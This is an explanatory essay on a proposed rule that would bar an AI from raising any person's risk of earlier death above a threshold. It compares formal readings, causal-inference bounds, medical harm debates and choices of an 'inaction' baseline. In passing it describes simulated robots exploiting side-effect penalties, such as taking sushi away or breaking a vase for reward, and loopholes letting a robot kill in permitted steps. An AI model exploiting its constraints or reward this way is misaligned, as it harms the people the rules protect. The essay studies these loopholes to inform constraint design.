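# Limiting each person's risk of earlier death: a probability constraint on what an AI may do

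## Where the rule comes from and what it says

A per-person constraint on an artificial intelligence forbids any action that would raise some individual's risk of earlier death above a fixed threshold, whatever good the action would do. Michael St. Jules proposed a one-sentence rule of this kind in 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. He meant it as a more exact substitute for the law against killing, and he called his wordings first attempts. The rule raises an old question in the ethics of risk about how large a chance of killing someone an agent may take for the sake of other people.

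An AI that pursues a goal needs limits on how it does so. Someone who tells a system to get medicine across a city as fast as possible does not want it to run over pedestrians. But a ban on doing anything that might kill someone would stop the delivery altogether, because every car journey carries some chance of a fatal crash, and so does sending a courier by bicycle. Such a ban would rule out almost everything else the system could do, so a designer who wants the system to be useful has to pick a probability above zero and let it take actions whose risk is below that.

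### Constraints and goals

A limit like this is a constraint rather than a goal. Someone with £20 to spend on dinner has the goal of a good meal and the constraint of spending no more than £20. They might walk further to the shop for a better meal, but they can't buy one that costs £21, however good it is.

A constraint on killing also differs from the goal of preventing deaths in that it governs only the agent's own conduct. A woman who has promised never to lie keeps her promise even when one lie from her would stop two friends from lying to each other. If her aim were for there to be as few lies as possible, she should tell that lie.

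At least one AI developer, Anthropic, now writes constraints of this sort into its instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, includes a list of "hard constraints", one of which bans helping any attempt to kill or disempower most of humanity. Anthropic describes these constraints as filters on the set of acceptable actions, and it does not want Claude to weigh them against anything else. The constraints also set no goal for Claude to pursue, so although it must never help with a bioweapons attack, they do not direct it to prevent one. Anthropic accepts the awkward result that Claude should not undermine human oversight even where doing so would stop somebody else's much more dangerous attack. In return, the company gets predictability and a guarantee that Claude can always comply with every constraint at once by refusing.

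Anthropic puts no number on the probability that triggers a hard constraint. The constraints apply mainly where Claude knows that an action falls into a forbidden category or thinks it "quite likely", and the company wants them to decide only a few flagrant cases. St. Jules had much smaller probabilities in mind, so the probability constraint would apply to far more decisions. Anthropic does consider small probabilities elsewhere in the document. It suggests that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm.

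### The question on the forum

St. Jules posted his question on 2 February 2020, according to the forum's index of posts on *Law*. He asked what problems would arise if programmers built limits on law-breaking into the objective function of an artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. The objective function is the quantity that the system tries to maximize. In his first example, the AI may take an action only if the probability that it breaks any law is below 0.0001. In his second, the expected number of broken laws, which is the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, must stay below 0.001.

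These two limits can disagree. Take an action with a 0.00005 chance of breaking a hundred laws at once, which otherwise breaks none. It passes the probability test, since 0.00005 is below 0.0001, and it fails the other one, because the expected number is 0.00005 × 100 = 0.005. Now take an action with a 0.0005 chance of breaking exactly one law. Its expected number is 0.0005, comfortably under 0.001, but its probability is five times what the first test allows. The probability limit ignores how much goes wrong once something does, while the expected number grows with every further violation. (The probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations, so an expected-number limit of 0.0001 would have been at least as strict as the probability limit in every case.)

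St. Jules preferred loose limits to a strict ban because an AI's surest way to avoid ever breaking the law is to do nothing. He also wanted to avoid lexical priority, in which even a slight difference in one consideration outweighs any difference in another. An AI that gave obeying the law this priority would give up any amount of useful work to make a violation even slightly less likely. Under a threshold, reducing the chance of a violation further stops mattering once it is low enough.

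He allowed for separate limits for separate laws, perhaps depending on how severe the penalties are. The AI would have to predict whether it was going to break the law, and its chances of getting caught would not matter. It might also have to account for future laws, including any that a legislature passes in response to its actions.

### From the law on manslaughter to a formula

Rohin Shah, a machine-learning researcher, answered that nobody has a definition of law-breaking clear enough to write into a program. St. Jules thought the task was more tractable, because interpreting a statute and checking an action against it seemed to him a narrower problem than getting an AI to do what people want. He argued that no literal reading of "maximize paperclips", a stock example of a goal that a machine might pursue too single-mindedly, includes a ban on killing people, but that the legal phrase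 "produce death" expands naturally into a numerical condition: with more than a certain probability, somebody dies at least one day earlier than if the AI had done nothing.

That phrase appears in the US federal law on manslaughter. The official text, govinfo's *§ 1112. Manslaughter*, defines the offence as the unlawful killing of a human being without malice. One involuntary form of it is doing, without due caution, "a lawful act which might produce death". St. Jules noticed that, read literally enough, the definition could apply to someone who helps another person procreate, because everyone who is born dies.

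A court would be very unlikely to read the statute that way. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, *16.4 Manslaughter—Involuntary (18 U.S.C. § 1112)*, requires the government to prove gross negligence and that the act played a substantial part in causing the death. But juries apply words like "gross" and "substantial" with common sense, and St. Jules wanted wording that an AI could apply without it. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who joined the discussion, confirmed that much of the law relies on standards such as reasonableness, which often leave the legality of an act unsettled until a jury rules on it. Two years later, O'Keefe nonetheless began a series of posts with *Law-Following AI 1*, arguing that making AI systems follow the law is a worthwhile way to improve the long-term future of AI.

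St. Jules proposed to rewrite the law on manslaughter. In his first version, the law would apply if "any particular person dies at least x earlier with probability > p" than they would have if the AI had done nothing. The test is whether an act brings a death forward. Helping someone have a child does not bring the child's death forward, because without the birth there is no date of death to compare.

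He added that something closer to stochastic dominance for the time of death might work better. One set of chances stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of living past each date, and a better chance for some date. He wrote that the condition could be a "disjunction", meaning several statements joined by "or". He did not write the list out, but it could avoid the problems of choosing a single x. If x is ten years, the rule does not protect someone with five years left to live. If x is one day, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a day counts as much as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing forty years. A list could set a looser p for losing days and a stricter one for losing decades.

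St. Jules wrote the second version after Shah objected that practically every action changes who comes to exist. This version forbids action A if any person "will have been born with action A and with inaction" and would die at least x earlier under A than under inaction, with probability above p. He called the approach "presentist/necessitarian". A presentist counts only people who are alive now, and a necessitarian counts only people who will exist whichever option the agent takes.

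Views of this family are person-affecting, which means they ignore anyone whose existence depends on the choice. A couple thinking about a second child reason this way if they consider their own sleep and what a sibling would mean to their daughter, but not how happy the new child would be, because that child will exist only if they say yes. St. Jules mentioned that he does not hold the person-affecting position himself. He seems to have used it because it fits what a law against killing covers. As far as he knew, laws do not deal with cases in which a choice determines who is born.

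Put in one sentence, the rule comes to this:

> An AI may not take action A if some person who is born whether or not it takes A has a probability greater than p of dying at least x earlier under A than under inaction.

The *person* is a single individual. The AI runs the test separately for each person, and one failure rules the action out. The *action* A is whatever the AI is considering. *Inaction* is the baseline the action is compared with. St. Jules suggested that the AI wait for its next request, switch itself off or take some other inconsequential default, though it is hard to say what that would be for a self-driving car. The margin *x* is how much earlier a death must come to count. The threshold *p* is the highest permitted probability, and "probability of dying earlier" can be read in more than one way.

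St. Jules gave no value for p in this formula. Suppose it is one in ten thousand, as in his limit on breaking any law, and let x be one day. A city asks an AI to demolish a derelict building. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a night watchman is still inside and would die in the blast, the AI may not demolish it, even to make room for a hospital. If the chance is one in a hundred thousand, the constraint allows the demolition, whether the city wants to build a hospital or a car park. The rest of the AI's objective determines whether a car park is worth that risk.

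### The exchange with Shah

Shah doubted that anyone could write the formula into a program. An AI might receive only camera images, and he asked how St. Jules would define "person" in terms of those, how the system would compute a probability, and what "inaction" meant. St. Jules replied that the AI would learn this in training, partly by reading, and Shah answered that a system able to read biology textbooks could just as well follow ordinary instructions. Shah also thought that checking every person in the world would take far too much computation. His other main objection was that any action might have butterfly effects, changing who talks to whom and so who gets hit by a car later in the day. If such effects are real, he argued, the rule would force the AI always to do nothing. St. Jules pointed out that the formula tests one named person at a time, and that the chance of any given action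 causing an earlier death for John Doe is extremely small. Shah withdrew the objection in his reply. In the same comment, St. Jules acknowledged that his rule would only limit each person's probability of being killed in a murder lottery, a scheme that kills people picked at random, and that this limit might be too high. He suggested adding separate limits on causing an earlier death for a random person, or on the change in the world's average life expectancy.

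John Doe, in St. Jules's comment, is an *identified* person, a particular individual known to bear the risk. A child who has fallen down a well is also identified. The victim of a dangerous road junction is *statistical* until the accident happens. Engineers may expect one death there next year among the town's 50,000 residents without knowing whose it will be. St. Jules's formula applies to each resident separately. If they all use the junction equally, each has a risk of about one in 50,000, well below a limit of one in 10,000, even though the engineers expect somebody to die.

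The formula also evaluates actions *ex ante*, by people's chances before anyone knows the outcome, rather than *ex post*, by what happens to them. If two brothers toss a coin for the last concert ticket, they are equal ex ante because each has an even chance, but unequal ex post because only one gets the ticket. An AI therefore complies with the per-person constraint when it takes a permitted risk, even if it kills someone, and violates the constraint when it takes a forbidden risk, even if nobody is hurt. A manslaughter charge, by contrast, depends on the outcome, because it requires a death.

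## What "more likely to die earlier" can mean

Suppose an AI is deciding whether to switch a patient from an old drug to a new one. It could calculate the chance that the new drug kills this patient when the old one would have kept them alive, or it could calculate how much the switch raises the patient's overall chance of dying. The first number can be 25% when the second is zero, and St. Jules's formula could refer to either.

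Let T_0 be the date the person dies if the AI does nothing, and T_A the date they die if it takes action A. The AI doesn't know either date, only how likely each possible date is. F_0(t) is the probability that the person is dead by date t if the AI does nothing, and F_A(t) is the same probability if it takes action A.

The *paired reading* forbids A when

> P(T_0 − T_A ≥ x) > p

Here the AI pairs a person's death under the action with the same person's death under inaction, and asks how likely it is that the first comes at least x sooner. The *distribution reading* forbids A when

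> F_A(t) − F_0(t + x) > p for some date t

Now the AI only compares two sets of chances. If x is a day, it compares a person's chance of being dead by 1 March if it takes the action with their chance of being dead by 2 March if it doesn't, and does the same for all other dates.

St. Jules's wording, in which somebody dies earlier than "they would have" under inaction, fits the paired reading. His suggestion about stochastic dominance fits the distribution reading. With x and p both at zero, the distribution reading permits A only if F_A(t) ≤ F_0(t) for every t, which is what statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. (At x = 0 the paired reading needs a strict inequality, because otherwise someone who dies at the same moment either way would count as dying earlier.)

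### How the two numbers are related

The distribution reading never gives a larger number than the paired reading. Anyone who dies by date t under the action either would have been dead by t + x anyway or loses more than x of their life. Therefore

> F_A(t) ≤ F_0(t + x) + P(T_0 − T_A ≥ x)
>
> F_A(t) − F_0(t + x) ≤ P(T_0 − T_A ≥ x)

This holds for every t, so an action that fails the distribution test also fails the paired test with the same x and p. The largest value of the left-hand side, or zero if it is never positive, is the smallest paired probability that the two distributions allow. Such limits are called Makarov bounds. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves a version for any numerical outcome, and the formula above follows from it when the outcome is time of death. When the distributions leave open whose death an action would bring forward, the distribution reading uses the smallest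 probability they allow.

The two numbers can be far apart, as in the drug example. Suppose we count only whether the patient lives through the year, each drug keeps half of such patients alive, and whether one drug works on a person is independent of whether the other does. The patient has a 50% chance of dying on either drug, so the distribution reading gives 0 and the AI may switch them. But the probability that the old drug would have worked and the new one fails is 0.5 × 0.5, so there is a 25% chance that the switch kills a patient who would have lived. (It is just as likely to save a patient who would have died.) Kallus gives an example with the same arithmetic and argues that nobody can honestly call a change harmless just because its average effect is zero.

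The patient's chance of dying stays the same, but the paired probability falls from 25% to 0 if the two drugs work on exactly the same people, and rises to 50% if each drug works on exactly the people the other doesn't.

Suppose a treatment cuts a patient's risk of dying this year from 1.0% to 0.8%. Out of 10,000 such patients, 100 die without it and 80 die with it. Those 80 might all have died without the treatment too, in which case it saves 20 people and kills nobody. Or they might all have lived without it, in which case it saves 100 people and kills 80 others. The probability that a given patient would live without the treatment but die with it can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.8%.

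The distribution reading permits this treatment at any threshold, because the patient is less likely to die with it than without it. Under the paired reading and a limit of one in 10,000, the AI may give it only if at most one of the 80 patients who die would have lived without the treatment. So an AI that followed the paired reading might have to withhold a treatment that any sensible patient would ask for.

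### Why a trial cannot give the paired probability

A bigger trial would not help the AI find out which case it is in. In a trial, researchers give the treatment to one group, withhold it from another and count the deaths in each. They can't tell whether a man who died on the treatment would have lived without it, because nobody goes through the same year both with and without the treatment. More patients would only make the measurements of the 1.0% and the 0.8% more precise.

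Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, worked out how far data can narrow the range of the paired probability. For an outcome with two values, such as dying this year or not, they call it the "probability of necessity and sufficiency", which is the chance that a person would die if exposed to something and live if not. Given experimental data, it is at least the rise in risk (or zero, if the risk does not rise) and at most the smaller of the chance of dying with the exposure and the chance of living without it. For the treatment above, the range is 0 to 0.8%. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation (2025)* extends such bounds to causes and outcomes with more than two values.

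The trial alone does not give a single figure. Tian and Pearl get one by assuming monotonicity, which means that the exposure never saves anybody. Under this assumption, the paired probability equals the rise in risk, and the two readings agree on whether the person dies this year. The assumption is often safe. The demolition would not save anybody's life, so the night watchman's risk from it is about one in a thousand on either reading. The readings differ for actions that help some people and harm others, as medicines do.

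Courts have used the same bounds to decide whether an exposure caused someone's illness. If the exposure triples the risk, and the exposed people were otherwise like everyone else, then at least two thirds of those who fell ill after exposure would have stayed well without it. In general, this minimum share is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. Tian and Pearl point out that courts have often required an RR above 2, which guarantees that the person would more likely than not have stayed well without the exposure. But the formula gives only a minimum, so someone with a lower RR may still have a good case.

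Knowing more about each person narrows the range. If a blood test reveals that only the old drug would save a patient, switching drugs raises that patient's chance of death from 0 to 100%, and both readings forbid it. Kallus proves that data determine the paired probability exactly only when, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the outcome under one of the two options is certain. Otherwise, each useful fact about the person can still narrow the bounds.

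But there may be no such blood test, because chance may remain even after every cause is fixed. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) studies this possibility using a treatment that does nothing, given to a patient whose chance of recovery is C either way. The outcomes with and without treatment are independent, so the treatment counts as harming the patient with probability C(1 − C). At C = 50% that is 25%, as with the two drugs. For a patient with a 99% chance of surviving the year, a sugar pill would count as killing with probability 0.99%, about a hundred times a limit of one in 10,000. If the world has this kind of chance, the paired reading counts a random change in who dies as killing.

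### The dispute in medicine

Doctors and statisticians disagree about which of these numbers should guide treatment. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that treatment decisions should depend on how the individual patient would respond with treatment and without it. They say a doctor should consider the probability that the treatment saves this patient and the probability that it harms them, as well as the difference between the survival rates.

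They also believe that more data can reveal these probabilities if some of it comes from people who chose their own treatment. Suppose 10% of people die in a trial that assigns treatment at random, but nobody who is free to choose is harmed. Then people must know, or sense, something about how they would respond, so their choices provide information that the trial lacks.

In the case at the centre of the dispute, a trial finds that 49% of men survive a deadly disease with treatment and 21% survive without it. From the trial alone, the probability that the treatment kills a man who would otherwise have lived is between 0 and 21%. When Mueller and Pearl add records of men who chose for themselves whether to be treated, that probability is exactly 21%. The treatment would therefore kill about one man in five, even though it more than doubles men's overall survival rate.

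Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, call this kind of harm "counterfactual" and contrast it with "interventionist" harm, which occurs when a doctor gives a treatment with worse expected results for patients with the same relevant features. The two kinds of harm correspond closely to the two readings of St. Jules's rule. Sarvet and Stensrud also discuss a version of "first, do no harm" by the statisticians Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang, which amounts to minimizing deaths while capping the probability that a patient would die if treated but survive if not. This is close to the paired reading, and Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that more people will generally die under such a policy than under one that simply minimizes deaths.

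A defender of the paired reading can accept the extra deaths, because a constraint on killing is supposed to hold even where breaking it would save lives. But in medicine those deaths include people the constraint is meant to protect. Under the distribution reading, the AI never has to refuse someone a treatment that makes them less likely to have died by any given date.

Sarvet and Stensrud also object that nobody could check whether such a policy had worked. Dawid and Senn (2023) explain in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that once a doctor treats a patient, nobody can ever observe the untreated outcome, so the effect on that patient remains unknown even after treatment. A regulator therefore could not audit a paired limit by counting deaths among an AI's patients, because the count would not show how many of those who died would otherwise have lived.

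Mueller and Pearl's exact figure for the paired probability is an apparent counterexample, but Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, show that it depends on very unusual patients. In the example, every man who would have declined the treatment dies if he gets it, and every man who would have taken it dies if he doesn't. An analyst who separates the two groups can find the harm with an ordinary comparison of death rates. Treatment raises the death rate by 70 percentage points among the men who would have declined it and lowers it by 70 points among the rest.

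They then prove more generally that trial data and data on people who chose freely together show that a treatment kills some people who would have lived if and only if the same data show that it raises the death rate among those who would have taken it or among those who would have declined. An AI that compares death rates therefore misses no harm that the data could show, as long as it compares them separately for the groups it can recognise.

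The paired reading still matters despite this result, because a limit also needs a burden of proof. If the AI may act unless its data prove that the paired probability exceeds p, it uses the lower bound, which is the distribution reading. If it may act only once its data prove that the probability is below p, it needs the upper bound, which can be very strict. For the men with the deadly disease, the upper bound from the trial is 21%, so with a limit of one in 10,000 the AI would have to leave them untreated.

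Watson and Beckers try to make a limit on this sort of harm usable. The rule they study permits treatment when the probability of harm is less than the net gain in recovery divided by a number λ, which sets how much worse it is to harm a patient than to fail to help one. With a gain of 28 percentage points and λ at 2, the cap is 14%. The trial alone is consistent with any probability of harm up to 21%, so it can't show whether the treatment meets the cap. Adding invented records of free choice lowers the maximum to 16%, which is still too high. If the doctor also assumes that the treatment doesn't lower the chance of recovery for any type of patient, the maximum falls to 11.5% and the rule permits treatment.

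Their cap rises with the treatment's benefit, whereas the per-person constraint has a fixed p. A p of one in 10,000 would still block the treatment at 11.5%. To get below that p, the doctor would need something close to the older, stronger assumption that the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived.

### How AI researchers define harm

The case for the paired reading is that it can distinguish between two actions with the same odds of survival. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover on their own. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but the first never kills a patient who would have lived without treatment, while the second does so with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. They write that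 doctors systematically prefer the first.

The distribution reading permits both treatments, since each cuts the risk of death from 50% to 20%. The paired reading forbids the second at any p below 10%. A patient who only cares about surviving has no reason to prefer either treatment. Whoever gives the treatment might have a strong preference, because any death under the first treatment is caused by the disease. So choosing between the readings partly means deciding whether the rule should protect the patient's chance of survival or prevent the AI from killing the patient.

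Richens and colleagues start from the counterfactual comparative account, a common definition of harm in philosophy, under which an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. They measure harm as how much better off the person would have been under a default action, or zero if they would have been no better off. The AI maximizes the person's expected wellbeing minus λ times the expected harm. If surviving counts as 1 and dying as 0, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the AI chooses the first over the second for any λ above zero. Leaving the patient untreated scores 0.5, so the AI ranks it above the second treatment once λ exceeds 3.

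Enough good can outweigh this penalty, so it is not a constraint in St. Jules's sense. Calculating the penalty also requires the paired probability, which Richens and colleagues obtain by assuming a causal model of how the treatment works on each patient. Using such a model, fitted to data from a randomized drug trial, they found doses that did much less harm than those chosen by the usual method and were no less effective.

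Comparing a death with what would otherwise have happened can also miss an obvious killing. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone deciding whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps. One shelters refugees, and the other belongs to rebels who are about to attack and kill them all. The drone bombs the refugee camp. The refugees would have died anyway, so they are no worse off than if the drone had done nothing, but most people would say that it harmed them. If x is one day and the rebels are an hour away, neither reading of St. Jules's rule would stop the bombing.

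Beckers and colleagues deal with such cases through a theory of what actually caused an event. To test whether the bomb caused the deaths, one may hold fixed some facts about what happened, such as that the rebels never reached the refugees, and then imagine there was no bomb. The refugees then live. On their definition, an event harms someone if it causes them to end up below a default level of wellbeing, and people can argue openly about where to set that default. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) extends the approach to how much harm an action does. A legal ban on killing would cover the drone, so St. Jules would need something like this theory, in addition to his formula, for his rule to cover it too.

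### What the margin does

In the paired reading, the margin x excludes trivial losses. Without it, an AI would violate the constraint whenever it had more than a p chance of shortening somebody's life by one second. But the constraint applies equally to all losses greater than x, regardless of their size.

This can lead the AI to prefer the worse of two risks. Suppose x is one year and p is one in 10,000. One action has a one-in-5,000 chance of shortening an old man's life by two years, and another has a one-in-20,000 chance of killing a child who would have lived for seventy more. The rule forbids the first action and permits the second, even though the first shortens the man's life by about three and a half hours on average and the second shortens the child's by about thirty.

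Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that ignoring the size of losses can lead a doctor through a series of switches to a treatment that the same rule would reject in favour of no treatment. In their invented example, patients with tuberculosis can go untreated, take strong antibiotics or take weak ones. Strong antibiotics leave at most half of the patients worse off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at most half worse off than strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds worse off than no treatment. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones, and then back to no treatment. The per-person constraint avoids this problem as long as it always compares with the same inaction. If inaction means continuing whatever the AI prescribed last month,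 the problem can return.

St. Jules's idea of joining several conditions with "or" would help under the paired reading. The AI might have to keep the chance of losing a day below one in 1,000, a year below one in 10,000, and forty years below one in a million. These limits would reverse the verdict on the child but still forbid the risk to the old man. If wellbeing is measured in years of life, harm in Richens and colleagues' sense is the paired probability added up over every possible x, so a loss of sixty years counts sixty times as much as a loss of one.

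A long list is much less useful under the distribution reading. Suppose a healthy woman has a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years, and an action has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing her immediately. If x is ten years, the AI compares her 0.1% chance of being dead today with the action to her 1% chance of being dead in ten years without it. The difference is negative, and it stays at or below zero for later dates because her risk of dying over any ten-year period only grows as she ages. The distribution reading therefore permits the action, even though its risk under the paired reading, with the same x, is nearly ten times a limit of one in 10,000. The two sets of odds can't rule out that the action kills her only if she was going to die within the decade anyway.

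A designer who chooses the distribution reading therefore has to keep x short. If someone's natural risk of death is 0.1% a year, even an x of five weeks roughly doubles the risk of immediate death that the AI may impose, from one in 10,000 to about two in 10,000. It may be simplest to set x to zero and rely on p to exclude trivial losses. If someone's death is equally likely to fall on any day over forty years, making them die a day sooner for certain raises their chance of being dead by any given date by at most one in 14,600, which is within the limit. This version still treats the loss of one year and the loss of sixty alike, because it depends only on the largest increase in the chance of being dead by any date, not on how long the increase lasts.

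## Who is protected, and what the action is compared with

St. Jules's second version protects only people who are born whether or not the AI acts, because it compares a person's date of death in the two cases.

### People who are born either way

He needed this limit because everyday actions change who is born. A child comes from one egg and one of about 200 million sperm, and a delay of a few milliseconds is likely to change which sperm fertilizes the egg. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) point out in *The Paralysis Argument* that anyone who affects local traffic slightly delays people who will conceive a child that day. They estimate that an action has probably changed a conception once it has affected, in any way, 700,000 days of people's lives. An AI that retimes the traffic lights in a city of 700,000 people would affect that many days on its first day.

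Suppose the new timings lead a couple to conceive Maya instead of the boy they would otherwise have had, and Maya dies of a heart attack at thirty. The AI didn't bring her death forward, because she would never have lived without the AI's action. But it helped cause her existence, and therefore her death. A rule that treated this as killing would stop the AI from changing anybody's day. The limit avoids this problem by not covering Maya.

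It also leaves out people whom the AI does kill. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, describes someone who can spill an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually turn poisonous. She thinks a constraint against harm should count against spilling it, even though nobody can predict when the poison will form or exactly what it will do.

Suppose the poison takes 150 years to form, so nobody it kills has been conceived yet. If an AI pours the chemical into the well at night and disturbs nobody, the same people will be born as if it had done nothing, and the rule protects them. If it pours the chemical in while building a factory that changes everyone's journey to work, almost every child conceived in the town from then on will be someone who would not otherwise have existed. The rule then permits the poisoning because the victims owe their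 existence to the project, but it is hard to believe that building a factory makes it acceptable to poison a well.

Unruh's own account of harm would cover these victims. On her view, people can be in a harmed state because they are badly off, even if they are no worse off than they would otherwise have been, and an agent can harm them by helping to cause that state. A designer could add a clause based on this view to the rule, but it would need a standard for being badly off, such as dying of poison before a certain age, whereas St. Jules's formula needs only two dates.

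The rule is also hard to apply to people not yet conceived. A commenter on the forum essay *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* suggests that each possible future person has an extraordinarily weak claim in advance, because they will almost certainly never exist. Any one of 200 million sperm could fertilize the egg, so a couple is very unlikely to conceive any particular child. If an AI contaminated baby formula that shops will sell in three years, the probability that it kills any particular one of these possible babies would be far below one in 10,000. The rule can protect them only if the AI assumes they will be born and estimates their risk of early death on that assumption. St. Jules's phrase "will have been born" suggests that he meant it this way.

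### Judging one action or a whole policy

An AI could apply the test once to a long plan or again each time it acts, and the choice affects who is protected. Take a plan to run a city's water supply for forty years. Compared with leaving the AI switched off, the plan changes the daily routines of millions of people, so within a few years nearly all newborns are children who would not otherwise have existed. Suppose that in year twenty the plan has the AI cut off a hospital's water, which kills a fifteen-year-old girl. She was born only because of the plan, so a test of the whole plan does not count her death.

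If the AI applies the test again in year twenty, it can't cut off the water. By then the girl is alive whatever the AI does next, and she would die sooner without water. Judging each action when the AI takes it protects everyone then alive, as well as anyone in the womb who will be born either way.

MacAskill and Mogensen expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by a single everyday action, such as a drive to the supermarket, also owes their existence to it. A system in daily contact with millions of people would reach that point much sooner. If it ran the city's water for a century, almost everyone alive there would have been conceived after the plan began, and a test of the whole plan would not protect them.

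### What counts as doing nothing

Shah agreed that an AI can often find a harmless default, such as waiting or switching off, but a self-driving car has no obvious one. A car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour on a motorway with its passenger asleep could stay in its lane, brake hard, pull over or cut the power. If inaction means cutting the power, and this gives the passenger a 50% chance of dying, the distribution reading would allow a manoeuvre with a 40% chance of killing her, even if the car could pull over instead. The rule would forbid the same manoeuvre if inaction meant staying safely in its lane.

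So the rule allows more when the default is more dangerous, which is worrying for systems that people depend on. If an AI runs the ventilators in an intensive care unit and they switch off when it does nothing, the patients die within minutes by default, so the rule barely limits what the AI may do to them.

AI researchers faced the same choice when they tried to stop robots from causing side effects, meaning damage unrelated to their task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, 2018) compares several baselines. The simplest is the starting state, and a penalty based on it counts any change in the world since the robot started against the robot. In one of the paper's simulations, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and this baseline gives the robot a reason to take the sushi away before the person can eat it. A rule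 about deaths with this baseline would hold an AI responsible for everyone who dies of old age.

Another baseline is the world as it would be if the robot had done nothing from the start. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a vase on a conveyor belt, which will fall off the end and break if the robot does nothing. The robot gets a reward for taking the vase off the belt, and can then put it back to break, because it would have broken without the robot. When applied to deaths, this baseline allows an AI that pulls a man out of a river on Monday to drown him on Tuesday, because he would have died on Monday without the AI.

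Stepwise inaction, the baseline that Krakovna and colleagues preferred, compares each action with doing nothing from that point on. On Tuesday, the man will live if the AI does nothing, so the AI is not allowed to drown him. This is the natural baseline for a rule that tests each action when the AI takes it, and it suits St. Jules's idea of an AI waiting for its next request.

It still leaves open what the AI will do after the action. Suppose a surgical robot is about to make the first cut in a routine operation. If it has to assume that it will do nothing afterwards, it must predict that the patient will bleed to death, so it may never operate on anyone. If it may assume that it will finish the operation, the first cut passes the test. But once the patient has been cut open, stopping counts as inaction and also passes, so the robot can kill the patient in two steps that the test permits.

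Unruh discusses a human version of this problem, which philosophers call letting oneself do harm. She treats it as one of the main challenges for anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it. A designer might require the AI to complete whatever follow-up made its earlier action acceptable, but St. Jules's formula does not include this duty.

Later work still requires someone to choose a default before the AI can calculate the reward or the harm. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues reward an AI for keeping future tasks possible, and use a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, to exclude tasks that would have become impossible anyway. Richens and colleagues' measure of harm also depends on a default action.

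### Failing to save people

If the AI does nothing, everyone dies exactly when they would have died under inaction. Both readings then give zero, so doing nothing always complies with the rule, even when the AI could have prevented a death.

Many philosophers accept a weaker version of this, the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than those against allowing an equal harm. Someone who accepts it can still think that walking past a drowning child is terrible. St. Jules's rule gives no weight to allowing deaths, so an emergency dispatcher that never answers the phone fully complies with it. An AI that is supposed to save people therefore needs a reason to do so from another part of its objective.

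The choice of default can also determine whom such a system may save. Suppose an AI dispatcher has an ambulance on its way to Ann, who will die without it, when a call comes in about five people in a burning house. If doing nothing means the ambulance continues to Ann, sending it to the fire makes her die sooner, so the rule forbids it. If doing nothing means the dispatcher shuts down and no ambulance reaches anyone, Ann dies at the same time either way, so the AI may save the five. The engineers who set the default would be settling a hard question about triage, perhaps without noticing.

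In some cases, staying still also seems to be a way of killing. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett in which an earthquake throws you on top of someone, who will suffocate unless you move. Most people would say that if you stay where you are, you do more than allow a death. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong to stay even if staying would save five other people. A robot that falls on a factory worker is in the same position, and St. Jules's rule allows it to lie there until the worker dies, because lying there is inaction.

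Bennett tried to explain the difference by counting the ways someone could have moved. On his theory, you make something happen if it depends on your doing one of a few specific things, and you allow it if almost anything else you might have done would have led to the same result. Staying perfectly still is one specific thing, so it can count as making something happen. But the theory also implies that a man kills someone if he lies daydreaming while dust settles on an electric circuit and sets off a bomb, and many philosophers think that's wrong. MacAskill and Mogensen say they don't know what makes the earthquake case a killing. A designer could avoid the question by choosing a default other than stillness, such as having the robot move to where it touches nobody.

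### Butterfly effects

Because inaction always passes, any argument that every other option fails is an argument that the AI must do nothing. Shah's objection about butterfly effects was an argument of this kind. Applied to people who are already alive, it runs:

1. Almost any action slightly changes who talks to whom and when people set off.
2. These changes affect who is in which accident, so some people die earlier than they would have and others die later.
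3. The rule forbids making anyone die earlier, and saving other people does not excuse it.
4. Doing nothing never breaks the rule.
5. So the AI must always do nothing.

The argument works even if the AI does not know whose death it brings forward. Shah wasn't sure such effects were real, but he thought it would be bad if an AI's behaviour depended so heavily on whether they were.

Philosophers had already made a similar argument about people. Nye's *Chaos and Constraints* (2014) begins with the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's example of a butterfly whose wings set off a tornado. Nye then imagines a hermit who tends his garden with as little effort as possible and spends the rest of his time curled up on the ground. Even this hermit makes millions of small movements in his life, and Nye thinks it virtually certain that some of them lead to disasters and others prevent them.

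Suppose the hermit's movements kill N people and save N others. By staying alive he also saves himself, so his life saves N + 1 people and kills N. Most people who believe in constraints on harming think that you may not kill one person to save five, which implies that you may not kill N to save N + 1. The hermit would therefore have to let himself waste away or kill himself. Nye finds this absurd and concludes that there are no such constraints.

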